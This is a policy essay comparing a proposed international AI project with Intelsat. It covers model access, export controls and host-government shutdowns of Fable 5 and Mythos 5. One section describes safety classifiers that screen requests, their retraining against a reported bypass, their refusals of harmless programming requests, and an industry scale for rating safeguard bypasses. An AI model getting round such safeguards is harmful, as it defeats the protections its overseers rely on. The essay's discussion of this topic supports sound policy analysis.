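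### Who decides that a use is dangerous

Intelsat relayed signals without having to judge their content. An AI provider has to guess what the user intends, because a model that finds a weakness in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help a criminal exploit it.

Anthropic says it uses separate AI systems to check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous. These systems also block many requests that are probably harmless, because the company would rather refuse some of those by mistake than miss a real attack. After the June shutdown, it retrained them to block a reported way around them in more than 99 percent of cases. It acknowledges that they now also refuse more harmless programming requests. A country in the restricted tier would have to accept these errors, while a trusted organization elsewhere could use the same model with fewer safeguards.

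Checking for misuse also gives the provider a lot of information about its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires 30 days of data retention from Fable customers so that it can study attempts to bypass its safeguards. If a joint project did the same, a foreign ministry's questions might stay for a month on computers run by an American contractor. Intelsat's customers faced some risk of interception, but Intelsat could relay their messages without anyone reading them.

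The project could publish its grounds for refusal and let users appeal to people who did not work for the developer. Article VII(c)(ii) of the Intelsat treaty let the Assembly call for measures to keep Intelsat's activities from conflicting with a general convention that at least two-thirds of the Parties had joined. An AI project could likewise base some refusals on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, which most governments have accepted. This approach would help little with cyberattacks, since many governments carry them out and no comparable treaty bans them.

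Anthropic is drafting a common scale with other companies for rating how serious a method of bypassing safeguards is. It would consider how much the method helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. This suggests that providers can agree on fairly specific criteria in advance, although the scale doesn't address which customers deserve access.

Publishing every detail would help attackers find the limits. The project could publish general rules and give the details to a small panel with experts from several countries. Someone would still have to decide doubtful cases under time pressure, and a government that distrusted the panel could reasonably fear that politics would influence its decisions.

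### The government that hosts the computers

The June shutdown showed how quickly a host government can interrupt access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those it employed. The company could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the government's security concern. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

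Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. The risk of losing access is therefore more than hypothetical, though one short interruption does not show that the United States will impose such controls often.

Later reports suggest that the government wanted a regular role. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com republished, cites two people who said that officials had begun to choose who could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Three months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models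 with foreign governments.

Even a close ally of the United States has had to wait for access to new models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official who said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, though the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. Britain would be a founder in Forethought's design, so these events are a serious warning for countries that would have less influence.

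Dispersed data centers would help allies keep access after an American cutoff, and Forethought would put half of them outside the United States. If demand matched the planned ownership, with 52 percent from the United States and 48 percent from everyone else, the foreign centers could in principle meet all the foreign demand. But they would need working copies of the model and permission to run it. The design's shutdown switches would not help, because they only let allies stop the model.

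American law can also apply to data centers abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for some foreign centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule covers operators outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the rule also expanded license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. One of these countries might therefore need American permission to equip a data center for the joint project.

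The legal authority for part of the rule is open to question. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access. But a foreign operator that relied on winning this argument in court would risk losing its supply of American chips before the case was decided.

A treaty could do more if the United States granted the necessary licenses in advance. It could allow an emergency suspension for 14 days, during which the host government would have to explain its reasons confidentially to the other founders. Service would then resume unless those founders voted to extend the suspension. Under this rule, the United States would have had until 26 June to convince its partners that the June shutdown should continue. Congress could still override the treaty, but that would be slower and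 more public than sending a letter to a company.

The project could also give each eligible country the weights of an older, less dangerous model to run on its own computers. This would protect the country from a cutoff, but the project could not withdraw the model if someone later found a dangerous use for it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The older model would therefore have to be weak enough for the members to accept its permanent distribution.

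### Rights to the next model

A right to use one particular model would lose value quickly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, and by September it was supplying Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations. Governments took two years after the American satellite law to reach Intelsat's interim agreements. If an AI treaty named the best model available when talks began, that model would probably be out of date before anyone signed.

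Intelsat mostly avoided this problem because its access promise applied to whatever satellites it owned, including better ones it launched later. The treaty's preamble also included the aim of using the most advanced technology available. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee access to every current and future model the project owned.

The members would probably object to sharing their newest models immediately, but they might accept a fixed delay. With a six-month delay, an eligible country would have received Mythos Preview in October 2026, when selected American organizations already had a model two versions newer. That might be good enough for the rural clinics, but it would be much less useful to a bank defending itself against attackers who had newer AI.

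The delay would also have to start when the project first used a model internally. Otherwise the members could keep the best version for their own research by never formally releasing it. Forethought's draft would allow this, because it gives countries in good standing access only to the models the project chooses to open. Some internal models might be too dangerous to share, so the members would need a way to make exceptions. An expiry date for each exception, or an independent review, would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for keeping a commercial advantage.

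### The case for joining

In its 2025 paper, its fullest account of the Intelsat model, Forethought argues that a joint project would give allies more access to advanced AI and more influence over it than they would have if the United States acted alone. The events of 2026 support this argument fairly well, since foreign users of Fable 5 had no vote on the June order and no international body to complain to.

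A financial stake would give members some of the profit from other countries' dependence on the project, even if they disagreed with its decisions. Countries in good standing would also share in the profits, but under Forethought's draft they would have little or no say in how the project ran. For them, equal terms and an effective complaint procedure would matter more than their small share of the equity.

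The draft's voting rules don't clearly protect users from losing access to a model. They list when to deploy a model as a major decision, but not whether to withdraw one. If withdrawal counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could use its 52 percent of the votes to shut down a model for everyone, even though it would need other members' support to take away one country's good standing. Members could prevent this by making any withdrawal of more than a few days a major decision.

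The United States might have its own reasons to accept stronger guarantees. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that recent restrictions have damaged trust in American AI and that Washington needs to keep its allies' support. Countries can also turn to China. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization within three weeks in mid-2026, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). The article lists investment, technology partnerships and a voice in setting standards among the benefits, but mentions no guaranteed share of computing from either group. An American-led project that offered one could be more attractive than its Chinese rival.

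### The case against relying on it

Kazakhstan's choice is also an argument against the project. A country that can buy from both sides has some protection from a cutoff by either. If the joint project gained the AGI monopoly that Forethought wants for it, even a country in good standing would have fewer alternatives than it has now. Intelsat's customers also depended heavily on one supplier at first, but losing AGI could affect much more than international calls. The access guarantee would therefore need to be stronger than Intelsat's just to make up for the loss of competition.

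If the monopoly failed, the project could face the problem Intelsat faced when cheaper competitors took its busy routes. It would have to recover the high cost of training a frontier model through its charges, while some developers reduce their costs by distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times. Moonshot has denied that such distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

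Suppose the project spent $2 to produce a million tokens and needed another $3 to pay for training, so it charged $5. A rival that copied much of the model's ability might need only $1 for training and could charge $3. Customers who did not need the newest model would leave, and the uniform charge would rise for those who stayed, as in the satellite example, unless the members agreed to subsidize it.

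The members might eventually prefer to sell the technology, as Intelsat's did. Forethought's draft would let them transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company by supermajority vote, but it does not require the company to keep serving countries in good standing on the same terms. After Intelsat's privatization, countries kept a right to fair access but lost equal rates, and their governments could no longer start arbitration themselves. An AI treaty could attach the access promise to the weights and every later version, so that no buyer could use them without accepting it. Enforcing the promise would also require a court that customer countries could use and funding that did not depend on the company.
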